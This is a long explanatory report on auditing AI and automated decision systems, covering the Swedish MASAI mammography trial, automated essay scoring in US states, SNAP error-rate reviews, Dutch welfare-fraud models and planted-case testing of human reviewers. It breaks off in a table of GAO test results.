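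Two readers still miss some cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70 to 72% in the German programme between 2011 and 2016. Others are found between screening rounds and are called interval cancers. An estimated 20 to 30% of these were already visible on the previous mammogram, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Double reading is also expensive, and many countries are short of radiologists.

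AI and radiologists can judge the same images independently. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's result, and any image the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus meeting, even if the radiologists had found nothing. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists plus AI did better than two radiologists alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI in the same study found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). This is good evidence that an independent AI reading can replace a second radiologist. It saves at most half the reading, though, and the consensus meetings take time.

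### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial gave the AI more influence. It ran at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022, and randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers 105,915 of these women.

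In the trial's AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas on the image. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the marks stayed hidden until they switched them on, which they were told to do only at the end of their own reading. They were also told to call back women whose examinations were in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

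Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. In the table, sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers that came to light later, that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
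| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% less reading, or about 1.2 readings per woman instead of 2.1. The trial mainly tested whether this reduction made screening worse. Its designers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because 1.18 is below 1.20, the procedure passed.

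The trial did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. Ecancer's report describes a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval for the ratio includes 1, which would mean no difference. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

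The rise in sensitivity also needs interpretation, because AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the gap, and some of the other 65 cancers would presumably have appeared after the two-year follow-up. A few might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive type of early cancer, which is encouraging, but they accept that some of the extra cases could be overdiagnosis.

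Even so, this evidence is unusually strong for a public system that uses AI, because the trial randomly allocated women within a working programme and followed them for two years. National programmes elsewhere have reported similar gains without randomising. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women in which the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while reading work fell by a third.

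The radiologists deserve some of the credit, because they kept false positives down by calling back only 38.9% of the women in the riskiest 1%. Most had more than five years' screening experience, and ecancer notes that the results may not apply to less experienced readers, or to other AI systems and X-ray machines.

### If the AI goes wrong later

MASAI measured how well one system worked while it was working properly. It did not test what would happen if the system later began giving cancers low scores, for example after an update or when a hospital bought a different X-ray machine. Such a fault would be particularly hard to catch because the score determines how many people examine each X-ray and what they expect to find.

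Suppose a cancer that used to score 10 now scores 4. One radiologist reads the image instead of two, and the system adds no marks because marks begin at 8. The radiologist also sees the low score before looking at the image. Hernström and colleagues intended this, because they wanted radiologists to know that cancer was rare among low scores and so raise fewer false alarms. This helps when the score is right, but a wrongly low score makes the radiologist less suspicious of an image that shows cancer.

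To illustrate the damage with invented rates, suppose two readers find 90 of 100 cancers that would normally score 10. A fault then gives 40 of the 100 a low score, and a single reader who expects to find nothing finds 65% of those, or 26. Two readers still find 54 of the other 60, so screening finds 80 cancers instead of 90 and misses twice as many.

The programme's own figures would be slow to show this. The AI would still process every image and report a plausible score. When software failures in the trial left 342 examinations without analysis, those women received the standard two readings, but a wrong score triggers no such fallback. The share of examinations that score 10 would also change little because cancers are so rare; the fault in the example would lower it from 7.2% to about 7.0%. The missed cancers would appear over the following two years, and MASAI needed 100,000 women to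 rule out a 20% increase in such cancers.

Trust in the AI may make the problem worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, in the first 80,033 women, AI-supported screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 and standard reading found 5.1. By the end of the trial, the advantage had grown from about 20% to 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the AI and perhaps trusting it more. Greater trust helps detection while the AI's scores are right, but it makes radiologists more likely to be misled if the scores become wrong.

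The software also changes in ordinary use. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on Norwegian images and found that the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% with the older one. For interval cancers, the figures were almost identical, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The update was an improvement, but it still changed which women would get a second reader, so a programme that updates its AI can no longer rely on the trial alone.

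Lång, who led the trial, told ecancer that programmes should introduce AI cautiously and monitor it continuously. To monitor it, a programme needs some readings that do not depend on the AI's score. It could send a random share of low-scoring examinations to a second radiologist who does not see the score or the first reader's decision. It could also hide the score from the first reader until she has recorded a decision. MASAI did not test this, however, and part of the gain in accuracy may come from seeing the score early.

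A benefit office that copied the MASAI arrangement could often check the software's sorting with a smaller random sample than breast screening requires. About six in every 1,000 women screened had a cancer to find, so a random sample of low-scoring examinations contains very few cancers. Wrong decisions on benefit claims are often much more common, so a sample of a few hundred low-risk claims can be enough to show that the software is sending difficult ones to a single official.

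## Re-deciding a sample of cases

In sample re-decision, the number of finished cases that officials have to decide afresh depends on how rare an error the agency wants to find. If a share *e* of all decisions is wrong, one randomly chosen case is right with probability 1 − *e*, and *n* such cases are all right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. An office that wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong decision has to bring that second probability down to 5%. Solving for *n* gives

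*n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − error rate)*

where ln is the natural logarithm. For an error rate of 1%, ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) is 298.1, so the office needs 299 cases.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cases for an 80% chance of seeing one | Cases for 95% | Cases for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 32 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.19% | 847 | 1,576 | 2,422 |
| 0.1% | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

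The formula leaves out the number of claims the office handles because, as in a ballot-polling audit, that number hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. This is why outside inspectors, including the one for US veterans' benefits, can work with small samples.

The person who re-decides the case also has to recognise the error. If she catches 80% of the wrong decisions she reads, an error rate of 1% appears to be 0.8%, and the office needs to sample 373 cases instead of 299. If she works from the same misread figure as the software, she won't find the error however many cases she re-decides.

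An office that finds no errors in 299 cases can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. Estimating the error rate takes more cases than finding a single error. If 5% of decisions are wrong, an estimate from 299 cases is typically within about 2.5 percentage points of the true rate, and halving that margin takes four times as many cases.

An office that spreads 299 cases over a year checks about 25 a month. If a fault causes errors in 1% of claims for a single month, those 25 cases have a 22% chance of including one of the affected claims. The office should therefore decide how quickly it wants to notice a fault and draw a full sample in each period of that length.

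### Why part of the sample has to be random

In a random sample, every case has the same chance of selection. Suppose the housing office decides 10,000 claims a month, 500 of them from people with several jobs. A random sample of 300 claims will include about 15 of those 500. If the software gets 5% of such claims wrong, the office has roughly an even chance of seeing no error among the 15.

A stratified sample solves this by drawing from each group separately, for example 59 claims from people with several jobs and 241 from everyone else. The office then has to weight each group's error rate by its share of the caseload. The first group makes up a twentieth of the caseload, so if 10% of its claims and 2% of the others are wrong, the overall error rate is 2.4%. Dividing all the errors in the sample by 300 would wrongly give about 3.6%.

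A risk-targeted sample consists of cases that look likely to be wrong, such as those where the software reported low confidence. It is a good way to correct errors because reviewers find more of them per hour. But the error rate in such a sample can't be used to estimate the rate in the rest of the caseload. The method also misses any fault that the selection rule doesn't flag, such as a scanner misreading 1,410 as 4,110 while reporting full confidence.

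Texas uses both kinds of sample when it marks its STAAR school tests. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, software scored about 9.7 million written answers in reading and language arts that spring. People re-marked about 10% of them, chosen at random, along with answers that had unusual features and those the software scored with the least confidence. In total, people re-marked 28.2% of the answers without seeing the software's scores, and their own scores became final. The software's scores matched theirs less often on the low-confidence answers, so only the random sample could show its overall accuracy.

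The software automatically gave some answers a zero, mainly because they were very short or mostly copied from the test, and did not send them to anyone. This happened to nearly 16% of third-grade essays. The random sample seems to have been drawn only from the remaining essays, because it contained 8.5% of all third-grade essays, which is about a tenth of the remainder. The agency's agreement figures also leave out the automatic zeros.

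Most of those zeros were probably deserved, since the short-essay rule applied only to essays of eight words or fewer. But if an upload fault had cut a long essay off after eight words, no sample would have included it. An auditor should ask which cases can never enter the sample, and have someone read a few hundred of them.

### The Massachusetts essays

Massachusetts also uses software to mark essays in its annual school tests, known as MCAS. According to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a page from the state's education department (DESE), software gives the first score in grades 3 to 8, and trained people re-read 10% of the essays. In grade 10, every essay gets one score from software and one from a person.

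In 2025 the software misscored about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, and the state learned of it from a school. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports that a Lowell elementary school teacher noticed in mid-July that some preliminary scores did not fit the essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, said that one essay's score appeared to be off by one point and another's by two. A third essay had received zero out of seven, and she gave it six. The testing contractor, Cognia, then had the affected essays rescored. The department blamed a temporary technical issue that it said was resolved in early August.

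The teacher could make the comparison because schools receive much of the evidence. According to slides by Cognia (2025), the early data include each pupil's score on each question, and the release covers about half of the essays in grades 3 to 8. The state therefore had a second way to find out whether the scores were right, but it depended on a teacher choosing to check.

A department spokesperson described the 10% human check when explaining the 2025 fault, so the check was in use that year. Crocker-Roberge suggested that re-reading 10% might not be enough, but a sample that size should have included many misscored essays. At an error rate of 0.19%, a random sample of 1,576 essays has a 95% chance of including a misscored one, and 10% of 750,000 is 75,000. If the errors and the re-reads were spread evenly, the sample would have included about 140 misscored essays, with practically no chance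 of including none.

The errors may not have been spread evenly. A temporary fault could have occurred after readers had finished most of their sample, or in a batch they did not sample. The published figures do not show whether this happened. The department spoke of one or two affected students per district, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is an average of nearly ten per district.

Readers may also have seen the software's score and followed it, or they may have given the right score and nobody acted on the difference. The department could check by listing which of the 1,400 essays a person had re-read before July. If no one had re-read any, the sampling failed. If the readers also gave low scores, the re-reading was not independent enough. If their scores were right, the state already had the evidence and needed an alert for when human and software scores differed.

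### A small fault in a large average

An alarm based on average agreement would probably not have gone off. If a person and the software normally give the same score to 70% of essays, but disagree on every essay affected by the fault, agreement falls to 69.87%. In a sample of 75,000, chance can move the figure by about 0.3 points in either direction.

Such a fault would barely affect the results of the Texas Education Agency's tests for its software. One test compares how often the software and a person give the same score with how often two people do. Another uses quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement in which 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and large disagreements count most. The third compares average scores and expresses the gap in standard deviations. The table shows the results of these tests for a fault like the one in Massachusetts, assuming that every faulty score is six points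 too low, that kappa is normally 0.80 and that the standard deviation is 1.5 points.

| Measure | Shortfall or gap Texas tolerates | Change caused by a 0.19% fault |
|---|---|---|
| Identical scores | 5.25 percentage points | 0.13 percentage points |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.10 | About 0.015 |
| Gap in average score | 0.15 | Less than 0.01 |

These measures help show whether software marks roughly as people do, and Massachusetts used them for this before it adopted automated scoring. *Analyzing the Use of Automated Scoring on Next-Generation MCAS Essays* (Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education, 2019) describes a pilot with very high agreement and a larger study in which software rescored almost 400,000 answers. High average agreement in a pilot does not protect a pupil whose essay gets a zero by accident years later.

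A case-level alarm goes off when the two scores for a single case differ too much. The state could send any essay to a third reader on the same day if the person's score and the software's score differ by four or more points out of seven. If the third reader agrees with the person, someone should check other essays that the software scored in the same batch.

If ordinary disagreements that large occur once in 2,000 re-reads, 75,000 re-reads would produce about 37. If a third of the 140 faulty essays were off by that much, as one of the three in Lowell was, they would add another 47, more than doubling the total. A cluster in one week would stand out even more. The alarm would miss the two Lowell essays with smaller errors, but once someone had found the fault, the state could rescore every essay it had affected.

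Some alarms work without a human score. One of the Texas codes flags essays that are very short yet score above the minimum. The Lowell essay calls for a flag on essays of normal length that score zero.

### Rescoring on request in Texas

Texas school districts can ask for a person to re-mark a test. According to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*, Dallas sent back 4,600 tests in 2024, and about 44% of them received a higher score. The district sent back thousands more the next year and says that nearly 40% of those scores rose. The Austin Chronicle, citing a July 2025 newspaper report, puts that share at about a third of more than 5,000 tests.

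Dallas chose which tests to send for re-marking, so these percentages do not show that the software marks four in ten of all tests too low. The district had to pay 50 dollars for each test whose score did not improve, which would have come to almost 129,000 dollars in 2024, so it had good reason to pick tests that looked too low. If it had picked 4,600 out of a hypothetical 60,000 tests, the roughly 2,000 whose scores rose would be 3.4% of the total. The true share marked too low could be higher, because nobody re-marked the rest.

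People also disagree with one another, so some scores would have risen even if a person had marked the tests the first time. To separate the software's errors from this ordinary variation, Texas could take a random sample of Dallas tests, mix in some that people had marked originally, and give them all to readers who know neither the original score nor whether a person or the software gave it.

That effort should start with the third-grade results. Of the third-grade tests that Dallas sent back for rescoring, 85% received higher scores. Third-grade essays were also the most likely to receive an automatic zero in spring 2024, and a review of the rescored tests could show whether the two facts are connected.

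The Chronicle reports that 38 campuses received higher scores in December 2025 after Arlington's school district had tests re-marked, and that some schools' ratings rose from F to D. A district that cannot risk paying the fee may therefore keep an F it does not deserve. The state agency told the Chronicle that it pauses scoring and reprograms the software if its scores don't match human scores closely enough. This protects against a general drift, but a few thousand wrong scores can still go unnoticed for the reasons in the table above.

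### From two scores to one in New Jersey

Jeffrey Hauger, who ran New Jersey's state assessments from 2010 to 2018, told Government Technology that from about 2016 one person and one automated system scored each essay. If the two scores were far apart, a second person read the essay. By 2025, software alone scored about 90% of essays.

For the new tests in 2026, the contractor, Cambium, assumed that people would read 25% of written answers. That is more human reading than the year before, but a state spokesperson said that people would review answers that the system identified as "unusual" or "borderline". If the software chooses the whole 25%, people may read many answers without checking any that it scored with high confidence. The spokesperson also mentioned regular comparisons with human scores, so an auditor should ask how many of the compared answers are chosen at random and what happens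 when the human and software scores for a single answer are far apart.

Steve Beatty, the president of the state's largest teachers' union, wants a person to verify every failing result. That would help pupils the software wrongly failed, who have the most to lose. It would not find pupils the software wrongly passed, who may miss extra help, so the state would also need to check a random sample of passes.

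### How food-stamp reviewers check each other

In the American food-stamp programme, SNAP, reviewers in every state re-decide a sample of cases, about 50,000 a year in total, according to *SNAP Quality Control* from the US Department of Agriculture's Food and Nutrition Service. The reviews cover mistakes made by both caseworkers and computers. Reviewers interview the household and verify its circumstances from several sources, so they can discover facts that were never in the file. Federal reviewers from the department then re-check about half of those cases. The department combines both sets of results statistically, so the federal findings can correct a state's error rate.

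eCFR's *Federal monitoring* sets the federal check at up to 400 cases per state among households that receive benefits. If a state disputes a federal finding, it can ask for an arbitrator who is "not directly involved in the validation effort". The federal check is still less independent than the state one, because federal reviewers start from the household's records and the state reviewer's file, and they do not have to contact the household, though they may.

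Wrongful denials get a weaker check than wrong payments. Federal reviewers re-check up to 160 refused, suspended or terminated cases per state to see whether the file has enough documentation to justify the state's finding. By the formula, 160 cases would be enough to reveal an error if 1.9% of such decisions were wrong. But reviewers can miss an error when a file looks complete only because it doesn't mention a letter the claimant sent.

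The headline figure, the payment error rate, combines overpayments and underpayments but excludes wrongful denials. It also excludes small errors, which for fiscal year 2026 are those of 58 dollars or less in most cases, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025). A household underpaid by 50 dollars a month therefore loses 600 dollars a year without affecting the rate.

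### When the error rate becomes a bill

The national SNAP payment error rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, up from an average of 6.6% in 2017 to 2019, according to AEI's *SNAP's new cost share requirement is a blunt but necessary tool* (2026). Under a 2025 law, most states with high error rates will have to pay part of the cost of benefits from October 2027. AEI, a think tank that supports the penalty, estimates that states will owe nearly $11 billion if they do not reduce their errors. *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (Lieb, 2026) reports that nine states already have error rates low enough to owe nothing at first.

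A state pays nothing if its error rate is below 6%. It pays 5% of benefits if the rate is 6% to just under 8%, 10% if it is 8% to just under 10%, and 15% if it is 10% or higher. Brookings' *The SNAP state cost shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* argues that the samples are too small for such narrow bands. The standard error of a state's error rate averages about 1.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 4.4 points wide.

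A state with a measured rate of 7% could therefore have a true rate anywhere from 4.8% to 9.2%. If it pays out $1 billion in benefits, its fair bill might be nothing, $50 million or $100 million. To shrink the interval to the width of a band, the state would have to review almost five times as many cases. The objection is sound, because a sample large enough to show managers that something is wrong can still be too small to decide a bill of this size.

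The law also rewards some very high error rates. According to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003-24*, a state whose rate for fiscal year 2026 is above 13.32% pays no share of benefits until fiscal year 2030. A state at 13% would therefore have a financial reason to let its error rate rise slightly.

Much smaller incentives have distorted the reviews before. *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate*, a September 2015 audit by the USDA Office of Inspector General, examined the reviews for 2011 and 2012. In all eight states they visited, auditors found consultants or "error review committees" working to explain away errors that reviewers had found, so that the state did not have to report them. Federal officials had fully reviewed the process in only three of those states in the previous ten years. The auditors concluded that the reported national error rate was too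 low, and recommended that USDA consider having federal or outside reviewers conduct the entire review.

USDA's food-stamp officials objected that the auditors had examined fewer than 2% of the cases. The auditors replied that they had chosen the cases at random, which is a good answer. By then, states had earned over $220 million in bonuses and paid almost $27 million in penalties since 2004. Far more money is at stake now, so there is a greater temptation to argue that an error should be removed from the sample.

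### AI tools that look for errors before payment

States are also buying software to find errors earlier. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* reports that Michigan's health department uses an AI tool to review cases before issuing benefits. David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that the tool had done 17,500 reviews in three months and had flagged more than $150,000 in "potential payment errors" in about 1,500 of them, or roughly $100 a case.

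A flag is only a suspicion until someone checks it. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case. The department says a human specialist remains responsible for every decision. Polish counsellors were likewise responsible for every profile.

Blake reports that Nevada has spent about $1 million on a product from the software company SAS, and that West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same product. Each month, Nevada's version scores existing cases by how likely they are to be wrong, so staff can start with the riskiest. According to SAS (2026), caseworkers used the first two months' results to identify $130,000 in monthly overpayments, while the state risked a $52 million penalty. Nevada says the system has not caused wrongful denials or delays. The company's announcement does not give a total for underpayments.

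Florida set aside 4 million dollars to lower its SNAP error rate. The evidence does not yet show that the effort raised the rate instead, although WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) reports that it "appears to have had the opposite effect". The state's unofficial error rate rose from 14.49% to 14.61%, which is small enough to be chance. Those figures also cover cases only up to May 2026, and Florida signed the contract in September.

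A tool that corrects claims before payment can help, provided the later review stays separate from it. Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia describe their tools as help for caseworkers, which leaves state and federal reviewers to judge the result. But SAS advertises that its product can also "calculate a more accurate SNAP error rate". If a state used the same system to correct cases and to measure the remaining errors, any error the system could not recognise would be neither corrected nor counted. Reviewers who saw the tool's risk score could also read low-risk cases less carefully, as radiologists may when they see a low AI score.

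A state can keep the review independent of the tool by drawing the sample at random, without regard to the tool's flags, and hiding those flags from the reviewers. The reviewers should still interview the household. The tool's operators should not learn which cases are in the sample until the reviewers have reported their findings. Otherwise, staff could use the tool to fix only the sampled cases, which would be a faster version of what the error review committees did.

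A tool trained on past reviews will learn to find the errors that reviewers count, so it may lower the official error rate while small underpayments and wrongful denials continue. A cautious caseworker might also respond to a flag by refusing a family whose income is hard to prove. This removes a possible overpayment from the error rate, which doesn't count wrongful refusals. In Florida, 22% fewer people received food stamps in July 2026 than a year earlier. Many of the people refused or cut off may not have qualified, but only reviewing a sample of those decisions could show how many did.

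A state could test whether a tool works by randomly excluding some new applications from it, then having reviewers re-decide cases from both groups without knowing which group each case came from. The state would need about 3,200 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 10% of cases to 8%. The average state re-decides only about 1,000 cases a year for federal quality control, so it would have to pay for a larger sample or wait several years for an answer.

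## Testing the live system and its reviewers with planted cases

Testers who randomly sample finished cases may wait a long time to find a rare kind of error, and they learn little about whether the officials who check live claims would notice one. They can find this out sooner by planting errors.

Planting test cases in a live system is a form of red-teaming, a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. Before launch, a red team usually tests the software alone, on prepared cases. An audit of a deployed system tests the version in use, along with the scanners, phone lines, reviewers and backlog around it. It can show that reviewers simply follow the software, or that a call centre waives a check the software made correctly. It can also do harm if a planted refusal ends up on a real person's file or an invented claimant receives real money.

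### Welfare-fraud models in Amsterdam and Rotterdam

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a machine-learning model, on old cases and then on live ones, with very different results. The model used 15 facts about each welfare applicant to select applications for investigation. Investigators could then demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, examined the project in a 2025 account.

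The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Officials re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. After the city gave some past cases more weight in the training data and others less, most of this bias disappeared.

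From June to August 2023, the City of Amsterdam used the corrected model on every incoming application, and its flags now had consequences. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The city had promised in the Dutch algorithm register to judge after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. In November 2023 it shelved the project, which a council of welfare recipients had sharply criticised when consulted, according to Lighthouse Reports.

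The journalists could explain only part of the failure. More than half the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real recipients, so the model's threshold was probably too low. They found no simple explanation for the reversed bias. The pilot also made comparison harder because the model entirely replaced the caseworkers' screening. If the city had left a random share of applications with caseworkers, it could have compared the two methods over the same three months.

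Privacy law prevented the journalists at Lighthouse Reports from seeing individual records. They designed tests, which the city ran, returning counts of right and wrong flags for eight demographic splits. This arrangement could work for other auditors, but the journalists had to trust the city's totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. An auditor in the same position should ask to watch the tests run.

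From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used machine learning to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by fraud risk, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. After nearly two years of requests and negotiation, journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained the source code and the trained model, but not the outcomes. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally disclosed it in the code of a web page of charts.

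To test the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and compared the scores. Nothing else had changed, so any difference had to come from gender. They tested all 315 inputs and found that the model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people, people short of money and people with weak Dutch, among others. The city's own evaluation had found the model only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. The code included a script to check whether some groups were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

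The journalists could not say how often the model was wrong about each group because they had no data on outcomes. Their findings also came after the city had stopped using the model. The Rainforest Journalism Fund links the pause in 2021 to government-backed auditors, who found that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data created a risk of bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that internal assessments had found bias that the city could not remove.

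These audits examined the models' scores and flags. An agency also has to test officials to learn how well they notice when a score or flag is wrong.

### What to settle before a test

An agency can place wrong machine outputs in the reviewers' queue, send invented applicants through the whole service, or try to get a false case past both the machine and the reviewer. The table lists suggestions for who should be responsible for these tests and how to prevent harm.

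| | Wrong outputs in the queue | Invented applicants | Attempts to get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises it | The head of audit, with the service director's agreement | An audit office or inspector general with legal powers; otherwise the agency head, after legal advice | The same, with written limits on what testers may do |
| How real people stay safe | Testers copy closed cases and change the identities; extra staff time keeps real claims moving | Testers use identity numbers that nobody has, take no scarce places and keep to a spending limit | Testers start on an isolated copy, block payments and never alter a real claim |
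| How test cases leave the system | A hidden code lets testers remove them from the queue, the statistics and any training data | Testers close the claims, recover the money and have linked agencies delete the records | The same, and testers lock away the forged documents |
| Who receives the result | Each reviewer sees her own misses; the head of audit and the service director see the rates | The service director, then the legislature or the public | A few people who can repair the fault, then the auditor; the public gets a summary later |

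Staff should know that the agency plants cases, but not which cases they are or when they will appear. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) lists "mystery shopping exercises" in its audit framework as an optional way to make sure reviewers' input is meaningful. As the ICO describes them, these exercises involve deliberately giving misleading information, so an agency that uses them needs someone outside the reviewers' team who knows which information is false.

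### Wrong outputs in the reviewers' queue

The first procedure measures the catch rate directly.

1. The head of audit fixes the number of cases, the kinds of error and the acceptable catch rate in writing before the test.
2. Two experienced officials separately decide each case from the original evidence. The testers use only cases on which they agree.
3. The testers attach a wrong output to each case, such as a refusal based on an income of 4,110 next to a payslip for 1,410. They include wrongful grants as well as wrongful denials.
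4. They add cases with correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.
5. They release the cases a few at a time, spread across reviewers and shifts, with payments and letters blocked.
6. They record each decision, remove the case and tell the reviewer about any error she missed.

Suppose the reviewers catch 42 of 60 planted errors, or 70%. The 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 80%, using Wilson's method, which works better for small samples than adding and subtracting a margin. The reviewers probably miss at least a fifth of errors like these, so the agency should not claim that they catch 90%. But it can't tell whether they catch 60% or nearly 80%. If the software gets 500 claims wrong each month and the planted errors are typical, about 100 to 215 wrong decisions get through.

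A firmer answer needs many more cases. For a chosen margin of error, the approximate number is

*planted errors needed = 1.96² × catch rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ margin²*

| Margin around a 70% catch rate | Planted errors in total | In addition to the first 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points either way | 81 | 21 |
| 5 points | 323 | 263 |
| 3 points | 897 | 837 |

Sixty cases can still reveal a large difference. If the reviewers caught 28 of 30 wrongful denials but only 14 of 30 wrongful grants, the intervals for the two catch rates would be about 79% to 98% and 30% to 64%, far enough apart for the agency to act without further testing. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a team that catches 80% of errors from one that catches 60%, the agency would need about 82 planted errors for each team.

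The calculation treats the 60 results as independent. If two reviewers produced all of them, the calculated figure mostly describes those two people.

### Weapons that are not in the bag

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for more than two decades, by inserting fictional threats into X-ray images. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that American checkpoints would soon introduce the software. Real weapons are very rare in baggage, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) cites research on this effect going back to 2005. The software typically adds a threat to the images of 1% to 4% of bags, partly so that screeners continue to expect one.

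When an agency's software improves, reviewers see fewer errors and may miss a larger share of them. A catch rate that the agency measured when 5% of outputs were wrong may therefore overstate the share of errors reviewers catch once only 0.5% are wrong.

Planting many errors at once can distort the test. If the software gets 5 of 1,000 claims wrong and testers add 60 planted errors, errors become about twelve times as common as usual, and the reviewers may become more alert than usual. The testers could spread the 60 cases over a year, or keep planting a few indefinitely, as airports do, so that the test conditions become the normal ones.

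Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million inserted images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years, to find out how many images it takes to tell a good screener from a weak one. With about 100 images each, the scores usually reached a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners reflected real differences and the rest was chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 159 images per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last.

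The number grew because scores rose towards the maximum, so screeners' scores differed less. The screeners may have become better at finding weapons, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport had to replace only a tenth of the images each year. A benefit office that reuses its planted cases will have the same problem. It also should not rank individual reviewers on a handful of cases each.

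The airport also sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items. Screeners found 79% of these in 1,184 tests, and those who did better on inserted images also found more of the real items. But scores on inserted images were higher, so a screener who spots 90% of them will probably find fewer than 90% of real weapons. Reviewers may also catch a larger share of planted claims than of real ones.

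One cause is that some inserted images look wrong. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Such problems were much more common among images of loose items in a tray (65%) than of bags (8%). A screener can learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons.

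To protect passengers, a screener who finds a fictional threat has to examine the same bag again without it. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe when the system reports that it inserted nothing. A benefit office should therefore reveal a planted case only after the reviewer has recorded her decision, and should never let her ask beforehand whether a claim is a test.

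### Invented applicants

Planted outputs test reviewers but bypass the application form, the identity check and the phone line. An invented applicant goes through all of them.

1. The authorising body approves the identities, the spending limit and a date for ending the test.
2. Testers write down the correct decision for each applicant. Some should qualify, and the others should fail for one specific reason, such as income above the limit.
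3. They apply online, by phone and through any intermediaries that real applicants use, and follow instructions as an ordinary applicant would.
4. They record which check noticed a problem, who dealt with it and what happened next.
5. They withdraw the applications and confirm that no payment or linked record remains.
6. They give the agency enough detail to trace each failure.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has repeatedly used planted cases to test subsidised health insurance. The federal marketplace that sells the insurance uses ordinary matching software to compare applicants' details with official records, and asks for documents when they do not match. The table shows results from four coverage years.

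| Coverage year | Invented applications | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 | All approved, though 8 first failed the online identity check |
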